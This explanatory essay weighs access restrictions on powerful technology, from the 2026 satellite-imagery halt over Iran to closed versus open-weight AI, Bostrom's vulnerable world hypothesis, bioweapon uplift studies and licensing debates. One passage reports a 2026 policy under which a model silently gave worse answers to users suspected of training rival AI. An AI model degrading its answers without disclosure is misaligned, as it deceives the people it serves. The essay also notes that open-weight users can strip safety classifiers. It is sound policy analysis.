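# Access restrictions on powerful technology: protection against abuse, or a change in who can commit it

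## What access restrictions are, and the two kinds of abuse they affect

An access restriction is any rule or practice that limits who may own, use or build a tool. Governments have long restricted technologies that can do great harm, such as weapons, surveillance equipment and cryptography. In 2026 developers and officials restricted frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Supporters expect a restriction to keep the tool from people who would use it to hurt others. Critics reply that somebody always keeps the tool, usually a government or a large firm, and that governments have the worst record of abuse. Some critics also argue that wide access protects a population against tyranny.

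### A case: satellite pictures of a war

Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. It sells the pictures to armed forces, insurers, commodity traders, researchers and newspapers. On February 28, 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Iran says the strike killed 175 people. According to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), satellite pictures were central to working out what the strike had hit, and a preliminary assessment found that the United States had probably carried it out.

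Planet began delaying its pictures of the region on March 6, first by four days and then by fourteen. On April 4 it stopped the regular supply. Alex Pasternack's *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that Planet told customers the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers for an indefinite, voluntary halt. Planet said it was worried that an adversary would use fresh pictures to target allied soldiers and civilians.

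That worry is plausible. *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of US Military Assets to China*, from the House Select Committee on China, gives an example. In it, Representative John Moolenaar wrote that a Chinese firm had published annotated pictures of American aircraft at a base, and that an Iranian strike then destroyed aircraft of exactly those types. He suspected that the pictures came from satellites of the European company Airbus. Airbus has denied his claims, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

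Critics of the halt doubted that it did much to protect the soldiers. "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem," Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR, and he guessed that embarrassment explained the rest. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works from public sources, said that outsiders most need pictures in the first one to three days after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even Lair's two-week delay would leave them without pictures during those days. Pasternack found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American seller, and they had other suppliers. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with satellite data, said in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that Iran can still get what it wants from Chinese satellites, while researchers go without.

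The limits have changed over time. Planet reopened its Middle East archive in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Four months later, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a New York Times report of restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

### The main forms of restriction

Planet's halt was a response to a request, not to a law or court order. Other restrictions are more formal, and most take the form of a ban, a licence, a list of approved users, an export control or secrecy.

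A ban forbids a tool outright, either to everyone or to some class of people. Clearview AI, which sells searches of a large database of faces, accepted a ban on some users when it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. JURIST's *Clearview AI settles lawsuit over facial recognition privacy* (2022) describes a permanent nationwide injunction that stops the company from opening the database to most private firms and individuals. Government employees on official business may still use it, but Clearview also agreed not to sell anything to agencies in Illinois for five years, as The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access* noted.

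A licence allows use on conditions. Since 1992 every American operator of commercial observation satellites has needed one from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. One condition, called "shutter control", lets the government order the operator to withhold pictures for national security reasons. Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, the constitutional protection of the press barely applies. The government has never formally used this power, CJR reported. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution, and in 2026 officials asked for pictures to be withheld. A bill that the House Intelligence Committee passed in 2026 would replace such requests with legal control over what operators may show the public, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization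 Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*.

Under a list of approved users, someone approves or rejects each applicant or each request. The satellite company Planet moved to such a system, which it called "managed distribution", in April. It would release pictures case by case when it judged them mission-critical or in the public interest, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

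Export controls stop a tool, or the parts and machines needed to build it, at the border. The United States has limited sales of advanced computer chips to China for years. Such controls restrict hardware far more effectively than they restrict what people make with it. According to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*, scientists at a Chinese satellite company used 16 Nvidia chips, designed to comply with the American limits of the time, to train a model to pick out aircraft and warships in satellite pictures. Anyone who has such a model can copy it and pass it on.

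Secrecy keeps outsiders from learning how a tool works, or that it exists, but it can be short-lived. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that copies an artist's style because they feared people would use it to deceive. One person rebuilt the technique in 11 days and published the result.

### Closed and open-weight AI models

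With AI, the dispute is mostly about weights, the numbers that developers set by training a model. These numbers determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights.

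Having a model's weights matters because the holder can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Training a large model from scratch can cost billions of dollars, but fine-tuning one costs little, so a person who holds the weights can adapt a general model to a particular purpose, good or bad. Elizabeth Seger, lead author of *Democratising AI*, said on a Carnegie Council podcast that most of the harms of release require only the weights, whereas many of the benefits, such as learning how a model came to behave as it does, also require the training code and other records that developers often keep back.

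A developer can release a closed model openly later, but nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that after release the developer can no longer revoke access, add safeguards or prevent misuse. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, had just urged the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, saying that a ban "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open models bring customers to Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips.

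Seger and colleagues also list options between the two extremes: gated access, models that run on the developer's own computers, and downloads with some components missing. But they warn against judging an arrangement by its stated intent. Meta limited the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. Within a week, somebody had leaked them onto a public file-sharing network, which made LLaMA an open-weight model in practice.

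### Misuse by the many and abuse by the holder

A holder is a person, firm or government that can use the full power of a tool. A restriction leaves only a few holders, instead of the great many that wide access would create. Two different harms depend on how many holders there are.

Misuse by the many is harm that private people or small groups do with a tool they have because it is widely available. Abuse by the holder is harm that a government or firm does with a tool it keeps while others go without. The satellite case fits these categories loosely, since the feared outsider was a hostile government, but Iran would have bought the pictures on an open market, as any private buyer could.

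A restriction lowers misuse by the many because fewer people have the tool to do harm with. The same restriction can raise abuse by the holder in at least three ways. People who lose the tool may lose a means of resisting those who keep it. They may also lose the means of seeing what the holder does, as happened to the journalists who had relied on Planet. Finally, a restriction puts somebody in charge of exceptions. Planet now judges which pictures of a war serve the public interest, while the government fighting the war is one of its largest customers. These effects are not inevitable, and a government that already had a tool and answered to strong courts might behave exactly as before.

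Critics of restriction make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The shift argument is that a restriction mainly changes who holds a tool, usually in favour of governments and large firms, and does not reduce abuse. The programmer Jeremy Howard applied this argument to AI in a well-known 2023 essay. The dispersal argument is that tyranny is harder to impose when many people have the tool.

Either claim can be true without the other. Even if face search by shops and private individuals has never restrained a police force, so that the dispersal argument fails for this tool, a ban on private sales could still strengthen the police. A company that lost its private customers would design its product for the government agencies that still buy it and depend on them for income.

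The satellite case is closer to the reverse. Widely available pictures did expose what officials had denied or left out, which gives some support to dispersal. But Planet's halt did not give the US government a monopoly on satellite images. Reporters bought pictures from Airbus and used free data from the European Space Agency. The Washington Post used images published by Iran to count 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Without Planet's pictures, though, reporters worked more slowly, with less sharp images, and were less certain of their findings.

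The two claims also require different evidence and different remedies. A long record of governments abusing tools they kept to themselves is relevant to the shift argument, but it does not show that armed or well-equipped citizens would have stopped them. Someone who accepts only the shift argument has no reason yet to give everyone the tool, and limits on whoever holds it might do more to prevent abuse.

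### A break-even example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. A million private people each hold a dangerous tool, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of using it to kill a million people. Together they create a 1% chance per year of an attack and 10,000 expected deaths per year (1,000,000 holders × 1/100,000,000 × 1,000,000 deaths). A state also holds the tool and has a 0.1% chance per year of killing ten million people by democide, the political scientist R. J. Rummel's term for killing by a government outside combat, including by deliberate deprivation. This adds another 10,000 expected deaths per year, for a total of 20,000.

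Now suppose the state takes the tool away from every private holder. If its own conduct stays the same, expected deaths fall by half. But the state might become more likely to kill if nobody is left to resist or expose it. If its yearly chance of doing so reaches 0.2%, expected deaths return to 20,000, the same as before the restriction.

In practice, restrictions are imperfect because people willing to break the law keep the tool. If half of the risk from private abuse remains, the restriction prevents only 5,000 expected deaths, and it has no net benefit once the state's chance of abuse reaches 0.15%.

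| Share of private risk that survives | Private deaths still expected per year | State's yearly chance at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 2,500 | 0.175% |
| Half | 5,000 | 0.15% |
| Nine tenths | 9,000 | 0.11% |

In general, let *P* be the expected yearly deaths from private holders before the restriction, *L* the share of that risk that survives it, *D* the number of people the state would kill, and *r* the rise in the state's yearly chance of doing so. The restriction lowers expected deaths when

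*r* × *D* < (1 − *L*) × *P*.

So settling the dispute requires estimates of the private risk that a restriction could remove (*P*), the restriction's leakage (*L*), and the rise in state risk (*r* × *D*). All three are harder to estimate than the arithmetic makes them seem.

The private risk has to be counted net of protection, because some private holders use a tool to protect themselves or others. How much that protection matters depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. If the balance favours defenders strongly enough, disarming everyone could increase the danger.

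Leakage is a share of risk, which can differ considerably from the share of copies that survive. Suppose a ban takes the tool from 95% of its private holders, and the 50,000 who keep it illegally are ten times as dangerous as the average holder was. Half of the original risk remains, so counting confiscated copies would make the ban look more effective than it is.

The rise in state risk is the hardest of the three to observe. A state with a 0.1% yearly chance of mass killing has about a 90% chance of going a century without one, and at 0.2% the figure is about 82%. Someone who watched a single country for a hundred years could hardly tell the two rates apart, although the difference between them decides the question in the example.

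Expected deaths also leave out some of the harm that restrictions do to people who were never a danger to anyone. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit group, pointed out in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that people also use Planet's pictures to follow refugees and manage farmland.

The larger omission is lasting loss of freedom. A government could use a tool to watch its critics, jail a few thousand of them and never hold a fair election again, and the yearly death count would barely move. A private attack ends, but a government that has removed every means of replacing it may last for generations. This harm can be added to the sum, at least roughly. If mass killing by the state would also bring a long dictatorship, and one judges the dictatorship to be as bad as another ten million deaths, then *D* doubles and a leak-free restriction breaks even at 0.15% instead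 of 0.2%. The adjustment does not always favour the critics of restriction, because frightened populations accept emergency powers. A private attack that killed a million people could therefore end a country's freedom too, and *P* would have to rise as well.

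## The case for restricting access

Many supporters of restriction accept that governments are dangerous. They argue that some inventions could raise the private risk in the break-even example so much that no society would survive if everyone kept access to them.

### An urn of inventions

The best-known version of this argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, since no society has been especially careful about what it invents.

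Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. He asks what would have happened if, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it had turned out that a bomb could be made with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to make that, with some help from treaties, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

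Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons could be made from common materials such as metal and glass. In that case, Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but explaining why would spread the secret, and few would listen without an explanation. Even if he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories, some of the students forced out of the field would guess the reason, and foreign scientists would find the method themselves. The government might then try to confiscate the materials, but no modern economy can give up metal, and broken glass would remain available for years. Bostrom expects that many cities would be lost and that survivors would live with informers, police raids, constant monitoring and summary execution for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil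 wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

His hypothesis generalises the story. If technology keeps advancing, he proposes, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. (Both world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share.)

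The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

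### Why a few people would be enough

Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation the "apocalyptic residual". Some might act from hatred or revenge, others from delusion, and a few just to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a country of 300 million people, one in a million is 300, and they would not need to coordinate.

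The more damage a technology can do in a single use, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would survive if five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device by working for a year. If the same group could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years. He treats such groups as realistic because al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

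Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk of them using a new tool to ruin a civilisation by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the tool will be or how many attackers it would take. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely, the range spans six powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers is a reduction of about 0.3 of a power of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which is 5% of that range.

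Bostrom applies this to changing people's motives, but the arithmetic is the same for a restriction that takes the tool away from half of the would-be attackers. In the break-even example, deaths fell in proportion to the number of dangerous holders, so a restriction that some attackers evaded still did a fair amount of good. Such a restriction does very little if a handful of attackers might be enough to cause the collapse of civilisation. Someone who favours restriction for Bostrom's reasons therefore needs one that almost no attacker can evade.

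### Policing everyone and governing every state

Some of the measures Bostrom discusses are ordinary access restrictions. Laboratories could check the background of staff who handle dangerous organisms. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of synthesis machines being sold to anyone. Governments and funders could also try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom supports steps like these but doubts that they would cover every case, since limiting access to materials, for instance, doesn't work when people already have them in their kitchens.

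Bostrom thinks states would need to be able to stop almost any individual before they act in order to provide general protection. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, watching everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output.

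Surveillance of citizens would not reduce the danger from governments. Bostrom imagines a weapon that lets a state destroy its rival's nuclear forces with little fear of retaliation. Each side would then be afraid to wait, and two governments that did not otherwise want war might fight one. Keeping this weapon out of private hands would not help, because the danger comes from states, which are its only holders. Bostrom's answer is global governance strong enough to forbid every state to use it. The same authority could deal with a country that refused to monitor its own citizens, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. For his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose order on the rest.

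Bostrom acknowledges that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use them to leave dissenters nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because the rulers would never permit a rival experiment that showed people a better way to live. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that a surveillance system would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who later wanted to turn it on the public. Bostrom calls a system built in advance and left idle "turnkey totalitarianism".

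Even so, he argues that waiting is also risky, because a surveillance system takes years to build and an attack could come with only days of warning. A careful system built in calm times might also be less oppressive than one that a frightened government builds in a hurry after losing a city. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before anyone can see the data. He leaves open whether such a system would be worth it, and says that his paper covers only one side of the question.

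Bostrom argues that very intrusive measures could be justified if a black ball exists. He does not estimate the probability that one exists or how often a surveillance state would turn on its people. In the terms of the break-even example, his scenario raises both the private risk that a restriction could remove and the state risk that it adds, but he does not compare the two.

### How AI models spread

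Whether an AI model could be a black ball depends partly on how far it would spread. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to expect a dangerous model to reach many people. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They did not think the models of 2023 posed severe risks to public safety, but thought the next generation might.

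The argument for restricting access starts from the point that many more people could afford to misuse a model than to make one. Creating a leading model took tens of millions of dollars at the time, while running a finished one was vastly cheaper. A model can then spread if its developer publishes the weights, if thieves steal them, or if somebody else builds an equivalent. Others commonly matched or improved on a developer's new result within one or two years of its announcement.

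The examples are uneven. Nvidia released StyleGAN, a model that generates realistic faces, in February 2019, and investigators found its faces on fake social media accounts later that year. A diverse group of researchers took about two years to reproduce and publish an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT. They used answers from an OpenAI model to fine-tune LLaMA, whose weights Meta had meant only for approved researchers. They later took their model offline because of safety and cost, but the code to rebuild it stayed public.

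In another case DeepMind, one of the richest AI laboratories in the world, took about seven months to surpass OpenAI's GPT-3. The capability spread from one large firm to another, but this did not make it available to the public. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not be typical and that some were harmless or useful. The cases support the claim that secrecy about an AI capability delays its spread by months or a few years. They are weaker evidence of how quickly a capability reaches the kind of person Bostrom worries about.

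Developers also do not know everything a model can do when they release it. Users found, for example, that a model solved problems better if they told it to think step by step. Further training and outside tools such as search engines can add abilities that nobody tested for. A developer may learn of these abilities only after publishing the weights.

Anderljung and colleagues call open release potentially "an important public good", since it lowers costs and lets academics check companies' claims. But they compare withholding a dangerous model to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it. Their proposals include testing before release, outside scrutiny, reporting to regulators and possibly a licence to deploy or even develop the most capable models.

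### Ability without the training

Dario Amodei gave a more specific reason to fear wide access in an essay published on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but one of the warnings bears on who should have the technology.

Amodei argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that until now few people have had both. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, self-discipline and a lot to lose. An angry loner who wants to kill thousands usually has none of these. The years of training required have therefore acted as an accidental filter. An AI model that could coach a layperson through a long technical project and correct each mistake would remove that filter. Bostrom's "apocalyptic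 residual", the group of people who would cause mass destruction if they could, would stay the same size, but many more of its members would be able to act.

The filter has failed before. Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. Amodei also mentions Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who he thinks was behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Terrorists are often well educated, which might suggest that training does not make people peaceful. Amodei replies that this is to be expected while attacks remain difficult, because uneducated would-be terrorists fail or never start.

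Amodei takes most seriously the objection that people who could carry out such an attack might not want to. Disease is slow, may infect the attacker, and has little appeal for anyone who fantasizes about combat. Many disturbed people could not stick to a project for months, even with help. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately after it becomes widely possible. But over several years and millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, and he does not want to rely on potential attackers' impatience to prevent it.

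Amodei's remedies do not require taking AI away from the public. Anthropic sells access to its models but runs a classifier, a second program that blocks answers useful for making a biological weapon. For some models this adds nearly 5% to running costs. Amodei worries that competitors will skip classifiers to save money, and he wants legal rules for AI companies and for firms that make DNA to order, along with limits on governments' own use of AI. But a classifier only works on a closed model, because anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can leave it out.

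### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Amodei's evidence that the danger is close comes from his own company. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues independently tested something similar in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

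The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model a standard sequence of steps in genetics research. Participants worked alone and without human guidance, and could read online forums but not post questions. The researchers randomly assigned them to an internet group or to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they learned their group.

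In the group with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Those percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person.

People could ask the best models of mid-2025 anything for eight weeks, with the safeguards removed, and nearly all still failed. This counts against the claim that any novice with a subscription was already dangerous. Laboratory biology seems to depend on practical skill that a chatbot could not yet supply.

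The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. With so few successes, a standard approximate 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The models could therefore have cut a novice's chances to a fifth or, as Amodei suggested, doubled them. The trial also didn't cover people with science degrees outside biology, whom Amodei worries about too and who may get more out of a good adviser than a complete beginner does. And a trial of ordinary volunteers measures average performance, but the fear is about a rare person with more money, more time and a stronger motive than anyone who signs up for a study.

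It is weaker still as evidence about later models. Developers have released several generations since mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared. Repeating the same design with each new generation could show whether the gap between the groups starts to open. Until someone does that, people on either side of the question can cite the same nine people in support of their view.

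### Whether many defenders outweigh a few attackers

Critics of restriction reply that releasing a tool also gives it to everyone who would use it for protection, and that these people far outnumber attackers. If one person in a million is dangerous, the other 999,999 might be able to help with defence. How much they can help depends on the offence-defence balance.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more. It uses contest success functions, which are formulas for the attacker's chance of winning given each side's effort. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

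A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders have the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and defenders fix every flaw they find. An attack needs a flaw that the attackers found and the defenders missed. Each flaw has probability *p*(1 − *p*) of meeting that condition, so the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰⁰.

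| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, attackers mostly benefit at first. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, defenders miss few that attackers could use. An AI model that was extremely good at finding flaws could therefore make software safer even if attackers had it too, although security might get much worse first. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that this pattern may help explain the effects of AI that scales up existing capabilities.

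The example also shows why supporters of restriction often want defenders to have the tool first. If defenders find 99% of flaws while attackers are held to 1%, the attackers' chance of having a usable flaw drops to about 1%. But a restriction that held back both sides equally could keep a society in the middle of the table, where it is worst off.

This assumes that a fix reaches every computer at once. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists the difficulty of distributing a fix among the factors that determine whether openness helps. Software fixes are often easy to distribute, since a company can send the same one to millions of machines. The paper cites researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's tentative conclusion that open publication of AI will tend to favour attackers as models become more capable. It adds that the many factors involved make the outcome hard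 to predict.

Disease, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's two models do not cover, is the clearest case in which having more defenders does not help much. A pathogen spreads from person to person by itself, while defenders have to notice the outbreak, develop a vaccine, make billions of doses and vaccinate people. A million extra researchers with a good AI model might shorten the development, but manufacturing and distribution could still account for most of the delay, and people would be dying in the meantime. Amodei makes this point about biology but is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders may be able to keep up if they invest enough.

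Cleaner indoor air, stockpiled masks and constant monitoring for new infections would protect people against an outbreak nobody had predicted, without depending on a fast response. Enough of these defences would weaken the argument for restricting biological tools. So the case for restriction is strongest for a tool whose harm spreads faster than any remedy, and for the period before defences exist. It is a poor argument for restricting AI models in general, because programmers also use them to find and fix software flaws.

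### Acting before the evidence is in

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thinks governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait for more evidence, though waiting might be reasonable when the evidence is this uncertain. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later became convinced that they had to.

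The restraint he proposes would bind governments as well as everyone else. States would agree to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would get around the limit, and inspect one another for compliance. People could still use existing models. Unlike most access restrictions, this one would prevent anyone from having the dangerous model.

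Such an agreement has to be in place before the dangerous model is trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few of those chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Deleting a model does not solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many machines and no known method can prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone.

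Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods. He cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, if nothing else changed. At the fastest rate, it would need fewer than 30 in two years, and inspectors would have little hope of finding them.

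Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so he recommends acting early and starting with steps that have few downsides. Governments would track where chips are, build tools for monitoring them, and require companies to report what their models can do, and the United States and China would begin talks. This approach is sensible because a government that holds back a model can always permit it later, whereas permitting one can't be undone.

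Restrictions, too, can be hard to undo. Sanchez's warning about surveillance systems applies to a worldwide system for monitoring computers, and a government that found it useful for other purposes might not give it up once the danger had passed. Some of the early steps would also change who holds the chips. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from large cloud companies instead. Small buyers would keep broad access to computing, but only as long as those companies, and the governments that regulate them, allowed it.

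## The case that restriction leaves governments and large firms in control

Some critics think that depending on large companies and governments for access to AI is more dangerous than letting the public hold the strongest models. The programmer Jeremy Howard made this argument in an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), which began as a critical review of the testing and licensing proposals by Anderljung and colleagues. His case against making developers guarantee that a model is safe has five steps:

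1. Anyone who holds a general-purpose model can use it for anything, so no developer can guarantee that it will never cause harm.
2. A developer who must guarantee safety will therefore keep the full model and offer the public only a narrow service.
3. People with the full model can use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of everyone else.
4. If AI becomes powerful enough, ambitious people and thieves will do whatever it takes to get the full model, or a position at an organisation that has it.
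5. A licensing board that decides who may build the strongest models will attract the same people, because controlling the board means controlling the technology.

Howard concludes that large firms, governments and criminals would end up with the world's most powerful technology, and that everyone else could use only what the firms chose to offer.

### How well the steps hold up

Supporters of restriction accept the first two steps. Howard compares a model to a computer, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to email a blackmail threat. Amodei likewise relies on classifiers that work only while a model stays on the developer's own machines. The developer also decides what users of its service get. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy Anthropic adopted in mid-2026 that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed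 to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, which they could do only because they had found out about it.

It is less clear that the leaders pull further ahead. Howard points out that Google has used AI to manage energy in its data centres and to design better neural networks, and that developers train new models on the outputs of old ones. But a lead grows only if the leader improves faster than others can copy. In the cases Anderljung and colleagues collected, rivals commonly caught up within a year or two, and in 2026 Moonshot AI could still publish a model as large as Kimi K3. The leaders may pull further ahead later, if AI systems come to do most AI research.

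Howard thought in 2023 that hundreds of companies and most governments could afford the roughly $100 million needed to train a leading model. Others could bribe or blackmail an employee for a copy, and others would seek jobs at the companies or at the government departments that oversee them. He called the licensing board "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

He also calls attempts to control AI "pointless and ineffective", because copies would leak and volunteers could train models together over the internet on their gaming graphics cards. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of a few all-powerful holders, who would lose their monopoly if copies spread to most of the public. Both claims can hold if copies reach criminals and well-connected people but not the law-abiding public. In the break-even example, such a restriction would leave much of the private risk in place and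 still raise the risk from the holder.

Howard thinks this matters only if AI becomes extremely powerful. If progress levels off, licensing would be a shame, "but we can live with that". Many supporters of restriction make the same assumption about AI's power but draw the opposite conclusion. His historical claim that only violence can undo very large differences in power is weaker. He also holds up the spread of voting rights as a model for AI, and Britain widened its electorate mostly through acts of Parliament, though often under pressure from protesters.

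Howard proposes regulating what people do with AI instead of who may build it. Anyone who used a model to cause harm would be liable. Governments would secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, and companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to it. Howard admits that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting every computer.

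Liability would do little to stop what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Securing equipment could stop some of them, but it protects only against methods of attack that somebody has already thought of.

### The replies to Howard

Howard wrote that the licensing proposal failed to address "one huge, gaping problem", the power of those who keep the full model, and added in a footnote that he had not seen anyone else address it. Anderljung and colleagues do discuss it in the revised proposal. They say that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict AI, and that companies could bend the rules in their own favour. They suggest that regulators should be able to act against abuses of market dominance, and that governments should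 support wide access to low-risk systems.

One of the lead authors has since said the paper acknowledged each of Howard's major points, though he agreed it should have said more about centralisation. A writer for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also worried about industry influence over the rules but still expected frontier AI development to need some form of licensing.

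So supporters of licensing had recognized the problem but not solved it. Anderljung and colleagues mostly ask questions about abuse by governments, such as who should hold the authority and which checks it needs. They also see part of the shift in power as desirable, writing that one aim of regulation is to move power from private companies to governments that answer to the public. Howard's argument is therefore more troubling where governments do not answer to the public.

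The disagreement is largely about what kind of thing AI is. Howard's favourite comparisons are education and voting, though a single voter cannot destroy a city. At a webinar in July 2023, people who had helped write the proposal asked him whether he would still favour open release if an AI system turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the vote. According to one of them, he replied that AI is not like an atomic bomb. He may be right, but his reply leaves open what he would do if he were wrong.

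### If the state is the main holder

Howard worries first about companies. He writes that groups with the full models "could become more powerful than any state", and that regulators would know less than the firms they were supposed to control. Others expect the state to end up with more power than companies, because it has an army and can seize their computers.

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether a totalitarian government could last for a very long time. He begins with the regimes in Russia, Germany and China, which needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A government with those aims would not necessarily become milder once it was secure.

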